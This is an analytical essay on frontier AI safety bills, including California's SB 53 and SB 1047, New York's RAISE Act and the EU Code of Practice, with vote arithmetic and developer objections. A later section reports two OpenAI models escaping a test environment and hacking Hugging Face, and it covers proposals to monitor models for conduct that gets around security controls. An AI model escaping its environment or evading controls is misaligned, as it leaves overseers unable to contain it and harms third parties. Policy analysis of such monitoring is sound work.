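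Projects added to win votes can also provoke a veto. President Reagan vetoed the 1987 highway bill, objecting to its cost and its special projects. Congress overrode him, and the Senate's 67 to 33 vote exactly met the two-thirds requirement. A sponsor has to count both effects, because the projects gave Reagan grounds to attack the bill and also gave members a reason to override him.

A road in one district costs each taxpayer elsewhere very little, so hardly anyone turns against a bill because of it. Most additions to AI bills are quite different. A price rule or a set of chatbot duties applies to companies across the state, and those companies can lobby every member. CalCompute was closer to a district project because it would have spent public money and regulated no one, although it was not promised to a particular district. The record of district projects is therefore better evidence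 about spending programs like CalCompute than about new regulation.

### Additions that sink a bill

A killer amendment is one that passes and causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* sets out three conditions. A majority must prefer the original bill to no bill, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer no bill to the amended one. These can all be true at once because the majorities consist of different people.

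The bill's supporters could save it by voting down such an amendment, even if they liked its content. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that they sometimes dare not, because the subject is prominent and easy for voters to understand, while the tactical reason for voting no is hard to explain. For example, an opponent of a frontier AI bill might propose letting parents sue chatbot companies. Some supporters would find it very hard to vote against parents. If the amendment passed, others who had accepted the safety duties but dislike lawsuits would abandon the bill.

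In the best-known case, from 1956, Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed denying federal school-building money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. The House adopted his amendment by 225 to 192 and then rejected the whole bill by 194 to 224. Scholars argued for years about whether enough southern Democrats would have supported the original bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, the political scientist C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues later found party counts from before the vote that listed enough of them as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass. Such evidence is rare, since the House hardly ever votes on both versions.

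A 1974 sugar bill is closer to policy creep. House members added two protections for sugar workers' pay over the objections of the Agriculture Committee's chair, who told them to "confine this to a sugar program". Another member warned that the bill might be "killed from overloading". The bill lost 175 to 209, and reports at the time said some Republicans would not accept it with the labour provisions.

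Sponsors and lobbyists warn of killer amendments far more often than researchers find them. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 amendments described as killers between 1993 and 1996, using archival records to trace what happened to each bill. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins studied the 134 measures that the House defeated in recorded final votes from 1953 to 2004, 26 of which it had first amended by recorded vote. After comparing who voted for the amendments with who voted for the bills, and then reading accounts of the remaining cases, they found at most five likely killers, including the Powell amendment and the sugar provisions.

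Five in 134 is under 4 percent, but an addition's chance of defeating an AI bill may differ from that rate. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that they could not count bills that leaders kept off the floor for fear of an amendment. Their figures also exclude vetoes and provisions that were in a bill from the start. Legislators may also remove a dangerous provision in time, as the US Senate did in 2025 when it voted 99–1 to take a limit on state AI laws out of a budget bill. Predictions that an addition will kill a bill on the floor are therefore usually wrong, but a warning that a committee chair or governor will block the bill needs separate evidence.

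### Counting the votes

An addition can cause a bill to fail even if opponents do nothing. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes and the core framework alone has 47. The sponsor can choose between two additions.

| | Core alone | With addition A | With addition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes gained | – | 7 | 9 |
| Votes lost | – | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Fails |

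Addition B brings in more new supporters but still fails. A sponsor can easily misjudge an addition like this, because the people who want a provision come forward early, while those who will withdraw their support over it may not have read it yet.

Adding both provisions may bring fewer votes than the sum of their separate net gains, because some members may want both and each has only one vote. Adding the net gains of five for A and three for B gives a total of 55. If five of the nine members who want B are also among the seven who want A, those five have been counted twice and the true total is 50. The sponsor still loses the votes of members who object to either provision.

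Promises are also less certain than votes. After the two defections, addition A leaves the bill with 45 firm votes and seven new promises, and at least six of those promises must hold for it to pass. If each promise has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the bill has about an 85 percent chance of passing. If each has an 80 percent chance, the bill's chance falls to about 58 percent. This is another reason to seek a few more votes than the bill needs, even when no opponent is making offers.

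The 47 may be the least reliable number in the count. A legislator who already plans to support the bill can gain by appearing undecided, because sponsors make concessions to undecided members. If four of the seven "new" supporters were always going to vote yes, the core already had 51 votes, and the sponsor weakened or burdened the bill unnecessarily. Sponsors can guard against this by asking members about the core alone before telling them an addition is on offer.

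### From votes to value

Passing more easily is no use if too little is left of the law. One way to weigh the two is to estimate the expected value of a bill:

V = p × (s + a)

Here p is the chance that the bill becomes law, s is the share of the core framework's value that the bill keeps, and a is the addition's own value, on a scale where the core alone, fully enacted, counts as 1. A harmful addition has a negative a.

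The chance of enactment, p, depends on the governor as well as the legislature, so an addition that wins votes doesn't necessarily raise p. Suppose a narrow bill has a 50 percent chance of passing the legislature and, if it passes, a 60 percent chance of being signed, which makes p 0.30. If an addition raises the chance of passage to 85 percent but makes the governor more reluctant, lowering the chance of a signature to 35 percent, p is still about 0.30.

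The share s falls when negotiators weaken the safety duties or when the addition takes enforcement effort away from them. For example, if half of the core's value depends on active enforcement, and the addition takes half of the time the attorney general would have spent enforcing the core, the core keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its value. An addition that comes with its own staff and budget might leave s close to 1. A lower chance of enactment is also a form of dilution, but p already accounts for it, so counting it again in s would exaggerate the damage.

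Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow bill has a 30 percent chance of passing and keeps the whole core, which is worth 1. Its expected value is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. A broader version has a 50 percent chance of passing, keeps three-quarters of the core and contains an addition worth 0.05. Its expected value is 0.50 × (0.75 + 0.05) = 0.40, so the broader bill is better.

Judging whether s exceeds a threshold is often easier than estimating it exactly. If the addition is worth nothing in itself, the broader bill is the better choice only if s is above 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. The sponsor then has to decide whether the compromise keeps more than three-fifths of what the core would have achieved. The same test works for a concession on the safety duties, like most of those Wiener made in August 2024. Such a concession adds nothing, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of enactment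 enough to make up for what it weakens.

### A second attempt

The comparison so far assumes the sponsor has only one chance to pass a bill. Legislators often try again, as Wiener did with SB 53. Suppose that if either bill fails, the sponsor can introduce the narrow bill next session, with a 40 percent chance of passing it. A law passed later protects people for less time, so its value is lower, say 0.8 times what it would be now. The second attempt is then worth 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32, but only if the first fails.

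| | Narrow bill first | Broader bill first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first attempt | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance that it fails | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Value added by the second attempt | 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224 | 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16 |
| Total | 0.524 | 0.56 |

The broader bill's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.036. It is still the better choice, but it now has to keep more of the core. If the addition is worth nothing in itself, s must be above about 0.73, compared with 0.60 when there was only one chance. A sponsor who can try again should therefore accept less dilution. If the narrow bill's chance of passing next session were above 62.5 percent, the sponsor would do better to start with the narrow bill and try again if it failed.

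This calculation also leaves out how a failure affects the next bill. If Anthropic was right that burdensome rules can discredit safety regulation, the failure of a broader bill might cut the narrow bill's later chance from 40 percent to 30 percent. The broader route would then be worth 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.52, slightly less than the narrow one, so a modest loss of reputation would be enough to reverse the choice. A failed broad campaign could instead improve the next bill's chances by introducing legislators to the subject and building a coalition that will support the bill.

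Once passed, a weak law may give officials experience and its sponsors something to strengthen later, which makes the broader bill more attractive than it appears in the table. Legislators may instead conclude that they have dealt with the problem. The formula can include either effect as a change in s, but vote counts can't establish which is more likely.

### The hardest numbers to know

The share s is probably the hardest to estimate. A sponsor can at least check p against votes on similar bills and ask members how they plan to vote. Nobody can observe how many catastrophes a safety duty prevented, and if none occurs, a strong law and a weak one may look equally successful. People who study the same text can disagree about whether it keeps 60 or 90 percent of the core's value.

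The *difference* in p between the two bills comes next. A sponsor sees what happened to the bill that went forward but almost never learns what would have happened to the other. This is why scholars took decades, and needed a set of old party counts, to settle on an answer about the Powell amendment. Estimating the narrow bill's chance next session also means guessing how legislators who may not have been elected yet would vote.

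Because the inputs are so uncertain, ranges are better than single numbers. If the broader bill's chance is between 40 and 60 percent and s is between 0.6 and 0.9, its value on the first attempt is between 0.26 and 0.57. The narrow bill's 0.30 is inside that range, so the formula doesn't show which bill is better, but it does show what people would have to believe to prefer one to the other.

Each side also has reasons to bias its estimates. Groups that want an addition tend to count every friendly legislator as a vote gained, including those who already supported the core, and to assume that s is 1. Sponsors who have spent a year on a bill may be too pessimistic about its chances next session, because pessimism makes almost any compromise look necessary. Safety groups may understate s while resisting a concession and overstate it once they have agreed to one.

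A developer that accepts the core of a bill but dislikes an addition has reason to exaggerate how many votes the addition will lose and how much enforcement effort it will take up. A developer that opposes the core can make the same argument and add that a cleaner bill would pass easily next year, since it benefits from delay whether or not that claim is true. Both may give the same figures for p and s, so a drafter can't tell the two apart by checking the arithmetic.

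Some of the shading is easy to limit. A sponsor can ask anyone who promises seven votes to name the seven legislators, and anyone who predicts defections to name the defectors. The people who will judge the compromise can write down the lowest s they would accept before anyone tells them how many votes it brings, because it is much harder to be honest about how much of a safety duty is worth keeping after learning that dropping half of it would produce a majority.

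## Why developers object, and how to test their objections

The way a developer objects to a bill often shows whether it accepts the bill's safety duties, though its forecasts of votes and costs do not. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that bills often carry extra provisions "to secure the votes needed for passage". But he warned that without discipline the result would be "policy creep and a patchwork of state laws". He thought such laws would be hard to enforce, confuse consumers and use up resources that developers could better spend on safety. He gave no example of a provision added to win votes.

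Developers, investors and trade groups raise six main objections to frontier AI bills: cost, scope, trade secrets, liability, conflict between state laws, and the risk that an added provision will cause the whole bill to fail. Most of these apply equally to the safety duties and to added provisions, so a drafter first has to find out which provision the objector means.

### Cost

Lehane's point about resources is most persuasive where the same few people would handle both the safety requirements and the added provisions. If a bill adds a duty on pricing or copyright, the lawyers and engineers who write the safety framework may have to handle that too, and even a rich company can't always hire more of them quickly.

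The usual reply is that the companies can afford to comply and already do much of the work. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that when Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and other developers were already doing. That answers the objection to the safety duties, but not to an added provision, which may require work that nobody does yet.

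AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) used California's privacy rules and federal regulations as benchmarks and suggested that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That estimate is too general to test an objection to one clause of a bill that covers a handful of developers. The test requires knowing how many people the clause would occupy at one company, for how long, and what they would otherwise do. The objection holds if those people would come off safety work, but not if the company already does the same work to comply with another law.

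Whether a provision is costly is also a separate question from whether it is relevant to safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such security is a core safety duty, yet it probably costs far more than publishing a price list. A core duty can also be wasteful even if it is cheap. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 but criticises its quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which developers must file even when nothing has changed.

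### Scope

In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would not protect startups (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). A fine-tuned model was covered once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever that cost. The computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so more models would cross any fixed threshold. From 2027, a new state agency could also change which models the bill covered, with almost no limit on its discretion.

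The firm was right about fine-tuning, and the August amendments fixed the problem. Its evidence about startups was weaker. It wrote that their training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million, but it cited the sums they had raised from investors, not the cost of training one model. It also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but these were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from a small firm. The figures were also for training a model from scratch, whereas the threshold applied to fine-tuning.

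A drafter can test the objection that a bill would cover companies smaller than its targets by asking for the name of one real company and the words that would cover it. California and Illinois have largely answered this objection by limiting most safety duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But an added provision can revive it, as the chatbot rules in Illinois's SB 3261 did by covering much smaller companies.

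Objections to vague wording are harder to test. In 2025, the Software & Information Industry Association called SB 53 "overly prescriptive" and complained of its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates", according to States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). A bill can be both if it dictates what a company files without explaining what would be good enough. But legislators can fix vagueness only by writing more detail into the statute or by letting an agency write it. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to make rules about the definitions. In the final text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature. Anyone who objects to vague terms should be able to say which of the two fixes they would accept.

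### Trade secrets

Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 did not protect the confidential information in audit reports, so a competitor could get it through a public records request. The objection is partly about safety, because details of how a company guards its models would help a thief as well as a competitor, and nobody can make them secret again once they are public.

A drafter can mostly meet the objection that disclosure would expose sensitive information by adding an exemption. Under SB 53, developers may redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A leak from a state agency, or a records request that succeeded despite an exemption, would show that the danger remains. If a company still objects after a sponsor offers both redaction and an exemption from public records law, it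 probably does not want any outsider to check its claims, which is an objection to the core of the bill. An exemption can also be too broad. If published frameworks are mostly redacted, the public will learn very little from them.

### Liability

Andreessen Horowitz argued that software makers face limited claims under existing law because a contract usually governs the sale and prevents the customer from suing in negligence over purely financial losses. SB 1047 would have added large penalties and court orders to shut down or delete a model, so startups that had built products on it could suddenly lose access. Executives would also have had to sign certificates describing a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative.

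The prediction about perjury is plausible, and Wiener dropped that clause. The argument about contracts is less relevant to catastrophic risk, because someone injured in a biological attack has no contract with the developer, and an injury is not a purely financial loss.

The best evidence on this objection is what happened after legislators removed the liability provisions. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare notes, and SB 53 did not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California had traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied. Anthropic endorsed the result, so its complaint about the earlier bill seems to have been sincere. The Software & Information Industry Association still objected, saying SB 53 had the same problems that led to the 2024 veto. An analyst for another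 trade group, Chamber of Progress, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti reported. That is almost the reverse of the complaint about SB 1047, though different groups made the two arguments, so no group contradicted itself. Still, a sponsor can't expect removing a liability clause to end all the opposition.

### Conflict between states

A developer trains one model for the whole country and has to comply with every state's laws at once. OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the about 1,000 AI bills then pending in state legislatures could "slow innovation without improving safety".

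Rules that differ do not necessarily conflict. A company that meets Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will ordinarily meet California's longer one too. Two rules conflict when a company cannot obey both, for example if one state requires it to publish something that another orders it to keep secret. Anyone who claims a conflict should be able to cite the two clauses. If one safety framework or one incident report would satisfy every state, the burden is mostly the time lawyers spend confirming that it does.

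CSIS found that the state bills broadly agreed but still differed on definitions and scope. Reason Foundation complained that the states were diverging, but it was describing an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which later moved closer to California's law. By July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on the core elements. By that account, the safety duties vary little between states, and the patchwork objection now applies mainly to the added provisions, where the states still differ. Moving an addition into a separate bill would not help, because a company facing ten different sets of chatbot rules would still have to follow all ten.

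Some groups object to any state law in this field. In August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047 premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Those efforts were mostly voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five months later. A claim of duplication is convincing only if the objector can name a binding federal rule that is likely to last.

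Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because its burden on trade between states far exceeded any benefit to California. It cited the Supreme Court's 2023 case on California's pork rules. Most of the justices in that case accepted that courts can weigh such burdens against benefits, but the pork producers lost. The firm added that nothing in the bill limited it to developers with a connection to California. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to companies doing business in the state. Adding a sentence to the bill could have settled that disagreement, but the firm did not propose one.

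### An addition that sinks the bill

Anthropic made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024. It appeals to companies because they can make it without opposing either the addition or the safety duties. But killer amendments, which cause a bill to fail, are rare on the floor, so the sponsor should ask which legislators would switch their votes.

The sponsor should also ask whether the company itself would oppose the bill because of the addition. If so, its prediction is also a threat, and the company may be able to make it come true.

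A company that wants an addition removed only to protect the safety bill should be willing to support the same provision in a separate bill. OpenAI did this with child protection when it wrote to Newsom on August 28, 2026, in support of SB 1119, a California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that its warning about policy creep was not a way of opposing child protection.

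### The EU's Code of Practice as a test

Companies usually have to support or oppose an American bill as a whole, which makes it hard to see which part they dislike. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI let them choose which parts to support. The Code, drafted by 13 independent experts, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to catastrophic risk.

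The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the companies that have signed.

| Company | Chapters signed | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | All three | Google signed but warned about effects of the AI Act |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Other parts harm innovation, and the copyright terms go too far |
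| Meta | None | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the scope of the AI Act |

Elon Musk's company xAI announced on July 31, 2025, that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI accepted that part of the Code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This is how a company behaves if it accepts the core and objects to the rest. Declining the other chapters changed less than it might seem, because the AI Act's duties on copyright and transparency still apply to xAI, which has to show by other means that it meets them.

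Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, so copyright alone can't explain its refusal. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025), without singling out a chapter. Meta may have objected to the safety chapter as well, or to signing any code the Commission approved.

The other 21 companies signed the copyright chapter along with the rest, so it did not stop most of the industry from signing. They may have signed without approving of it, though. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. These can reach 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models,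 block market access*.

Dividing the Code into separate chapters avoided the risk that xAI would refuse to sign the safety provisions because of copyright. Legislators can't usually pass a bill in optional parts, but a sponsor can ask each company which parts it would support as separate bills.

### How OpenAI's position changed

On August 21, 2024, the day Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious approval, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it. OpenAI argued that only the federal government had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states competing for the few experts would spread them too thinly. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. OpenAI thought states could usefully legislate on hiring bias and deepfakes and help to build data centres.

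OpenAI wanted the state to leave catastrophic risk alone and work on the kinds of subjects that legislators tend to add to safety bills, which is nearly the opposite of complaining about policy creep.

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board as matters for federal agencies, though it had not asked for changes to any of them. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would. He added that a company could not escape the bill by leaving California, and that the industry had threatened to leave over the state's privacy law but had not done so.

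A year later, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's Code or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). It also asked him to exempt smaller companies and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California environmental law that people often blame for blocking housing.

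In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds distinguished harmonising rules from substituting one set for another. Harmonised rules share definitions and paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have accepted a voluntary commitment in place of its law. A company would have qualified by signing, without having to prove that it had kept its promises, and Lehane did not specify whether signing a single chapter, as xAI did, would have been enough. The proposal would have removed duplicate work, but also most of the state's power to enforce the core.

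OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It then backed the laws in New York and Illinois as part of an approach called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until Congress adopts them as a national standard.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener called choosing the narrower law a mistake.

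On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the monitoring request, which is far closer to statutory language than anything in OpenAI's two earlier letters. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. These duties would bind the same companies as the rest of SB 53 and deal with models that escape human control, so they would strengthen the core, even though the harm they target can be much smaller than a catastrophe. With only days left in the legislative session, it was unclear whether legislators could act in time.

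On September 9, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One was SB 1119, and the others covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them but reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to change their text, but Newsom could still veto them.

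Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". The Next Web reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found a similar line in the August request "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

### Do such requests protect incumbents?

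Large companies can gain from rules that cost their smaller rivals more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed duties could create a regulatory "moat", because newer companies would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2025 to argue for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same argument about SB 1047, saying that big software companies have "armies of lawyers".

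OpenAI said it made the August request to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". In September, Lehane wrote that federal safety rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not entrench incumbents. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely set their own rules.

Whether the new duties would protect OpenAI from competition depends mostly on the revenue threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size. Under a $500 million threshold, a company with $400 million in revenue would be exempt, one just above the threshold would spend about 4 percent of its revenue, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent. If the new duties keep SB 53's threshold for large developers, they would do little to startups. They could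 still give the largest companies an advantage over those just above the threshold and discourage others from crossing it. A request to lower the threshold, or to require a method that only one company sells or has mastered, would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors.

OpenAI's motive can't be determined from its conduct. By September it had expanded its monitoring during training and evaluation. A company in that position would want its rivals to bear the same cost, whether it hoped to hold them back or feared they would skip the safeguards. Either way, the drafter has to decide whether monitoring would have caught the July hack sooner and whether a cheaper requirement would work as well.

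### A checklist for objections

1. Does the company name a clause? If it does, the drafter has something to fix. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer" only for copies and modified versions, not for the original model. The final text applied the limit to both.
2. Does it offer replacement text? A large company with lobbyists and lawyers can write a paragraph. If it won't, there may be no wording it would accept. A startup may simply have nobody to draft one.
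3. Does it support the core once the clause is gone? The sponsor should get the answer in writing before giving the clause up. Opposing the core is a legitimate position, but removing additions will not win over a company that holds it.
4. Does it take the same view elsewhere? Amazon and Google signed all of the EU's Code, while NetChoice, a trade group to which both belong, urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. A company can consistently accept a voluntary code and oppose a binding law, but the sponsor should ask whether the trade group speaks for its members.

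| Objection | Names a clause? | Offers replacement text? | Supports the core without it? | Same view elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047 | Yes, by section number | Almost none | No, saw essentially no benefit to California | Yes, also critical of EU rules |
| OpenAI on SB 1047 | Only as examples of federal matters | No | Only in federal law | No, later backed state laws |
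| OpenAI on SB 53, August 2025 | No | Yes, in outline | Only after the bill became law | In part, accepted safety duties in the EU |
| OpenAI on policy creep, July 2026 | No | A list of core elements | Yes | In part, its federal list adds security standards and whistleblower protection |
| xAI on the EU's Code | Names the copyright provisions | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta on the EU's Code | No | No | No | Its trade group opposed the RAISE Act |

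An objection can score poorly and still be right. Andreessen Horowitz opposed all of SB 1047 but found real faults in the bill's rules on fine-tuning and shutdown.

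## Changing the text before the final vote: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025, legislators met many of the industry's objections by changing SB 53 in the last two weeks of California's session and the RAISE Act after both chambers in New York had voted on it. Removing an added provision can leave a bill's safety duties intact, but softening a duty or reducing a fine weakens its core safety rules. Telling which happened requires comparing the versions of each bill.

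### SB 53 version by version

LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists seven sets of amendments to Senator Wiener's SB 53 between February and September 2025. The version that the Senate passed on May 28, by 37 votes to 0, protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created a consortium to plan CalCompute. Wiener did not add the requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents until July 8. Three weeks earlier, the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had published its final report, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says "perhaps gave the green light".

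So the additions came first, and the core safety framework came later, as an amendment. The whole framework would count as policy creep when compared with the text the Senate had passed, but not when compared with what Wiener had been trying to do since 2023.

| Provision | Added | Changed or removed | Final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Before the Senate vote in May | Lost contractors by September 5 | Covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
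| CalCompute | Before the Senate vote in May | Little change after July | A consortium plans the cluster if a budget funds it |
| Published safety framework | July 8 | Less detail by September 5 | The developer describes how it "approaches" ten topics |
| Internal-use risk assessments | July 8, for publication | No longer public by September 5 | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Penalties | July 8, with the amount left open | Up to $10 million on July 17, less by September 5 | Up to $1 million per violation |
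| Third-party audit | July 17 | Gone by September 5 | None |
| Override of local rules | By September 5 | No change | Covers local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risk adopted since January 1, 2025 |

"By September 5" covers two sets of amendments. The first, dated September 2, followed a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and the second, dated September 5, came on the floor. Knowing which set included each change would help show who wanted it, but the Assembly's later list of changes doesn't separate the two.

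Anyone can make such a table from public records. The bill's history gives the dates, the printed versions show what changed, and committee analyses sometimes explain why. But the analyses can describe outdated text. In September, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) printed a statement from Wiener's office saying that the attorney general could adjust who the bill covered, although the September 5 text had removed that power. Lobbyists can also rely on outdated text. In July, the trade group Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the current version.

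### The audit requirement

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the audit for its hearing on July 16, and Wiener agreed to it. Starting in 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. Identifying unclear provisions mattered at least as much as checking compliance, because a developer can hardly violate a vague promise. The attorney general would have received a summary within 30 days.

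The committee argued that the public should not expect every developer to assess itself, just as teachers don't let students grade their own exams. Newsom's expert group had recommended third-party assessment. Commenters on the group's draft had warned that there were few qualified auditors and no settled standards, and the committee chose 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow.

The committee also cited an audit requirement that it believed New York's legislature had just passed in the RAISE Act, but it was probably mistaken. It cited the bill's "A" print, while the legislature passed the "B" print, as the text of the later amendment from the New York State Senate shows. Legislators had already removed the audits by then, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's audit requirement therefore seems to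 have been based partly on one that New York had already dropped.

The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. In an analysis for a second hearing, on September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the audit first in a list of provisions that legislators had narrowed or dropped "to address opposition concerns". It is unclear whose concerns these were. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote a letter on July 12, before the committee had added the audit, and the passages of their September letter that the committee printed don't mention audits.

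The audits were cut but CalCompute survived, even though appropriations committees look for provisions that cost the state money. State officials estimated that the CalCompute consortium would cost $2.5 million, whereas developers would have paid for the audits. CalCompute may have survived because it would cost nothing until a later budget funded it. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on its own duties under the bill and told legislators that it could not absorb the cost. That estimate seems to date from when the attorney general was to receive the incident reports, a job that later moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

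The audit was an addition in the strict sense, because the core framework can work without it. But removing it was very different from deleting SB 1047's price rule, because the state would have learned from the audit whether developers were keeping their safety commitments. Without it, the duties are worded the same but are harder to enforce, which is a form of dilution. The loss was not immediate, since no audit was due before 2030 and legislators could restore the requirement before then. For now, a developer only has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and, when it releases a model, how far they were involved, so a company that used none could probably comply by saying so.

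### Other changes in September

Cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million weakened the core, but the final text also raised the limit for minor violations. In the July text, the $10 million limit applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The first such violation carried up to $1 million. Lesser violations carried up to $100,000 or $10,000, and a company that unknowingly published a document late had 30 days to correct a first mistake without paying anything. The final text has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. That is a tenth of the old limit for the worst repeat violations and a hundred times the old limit for an innocent filing error. The trade groups complained of a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

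Withholding internal-use risk assessments from publication also partly weakened the core. These assessments cover models that a company uses itself, often before release, when a model might already be able to get around the company's controls. The July text required developers to publish them. Under the final text, developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from the public records law. The state still learns something about the risk, but outside researchers can't check the company's reasoning. There was a real argument for secrecy, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but legislators could have relied on the July text's provision letting developers redact anything that would endanger security.

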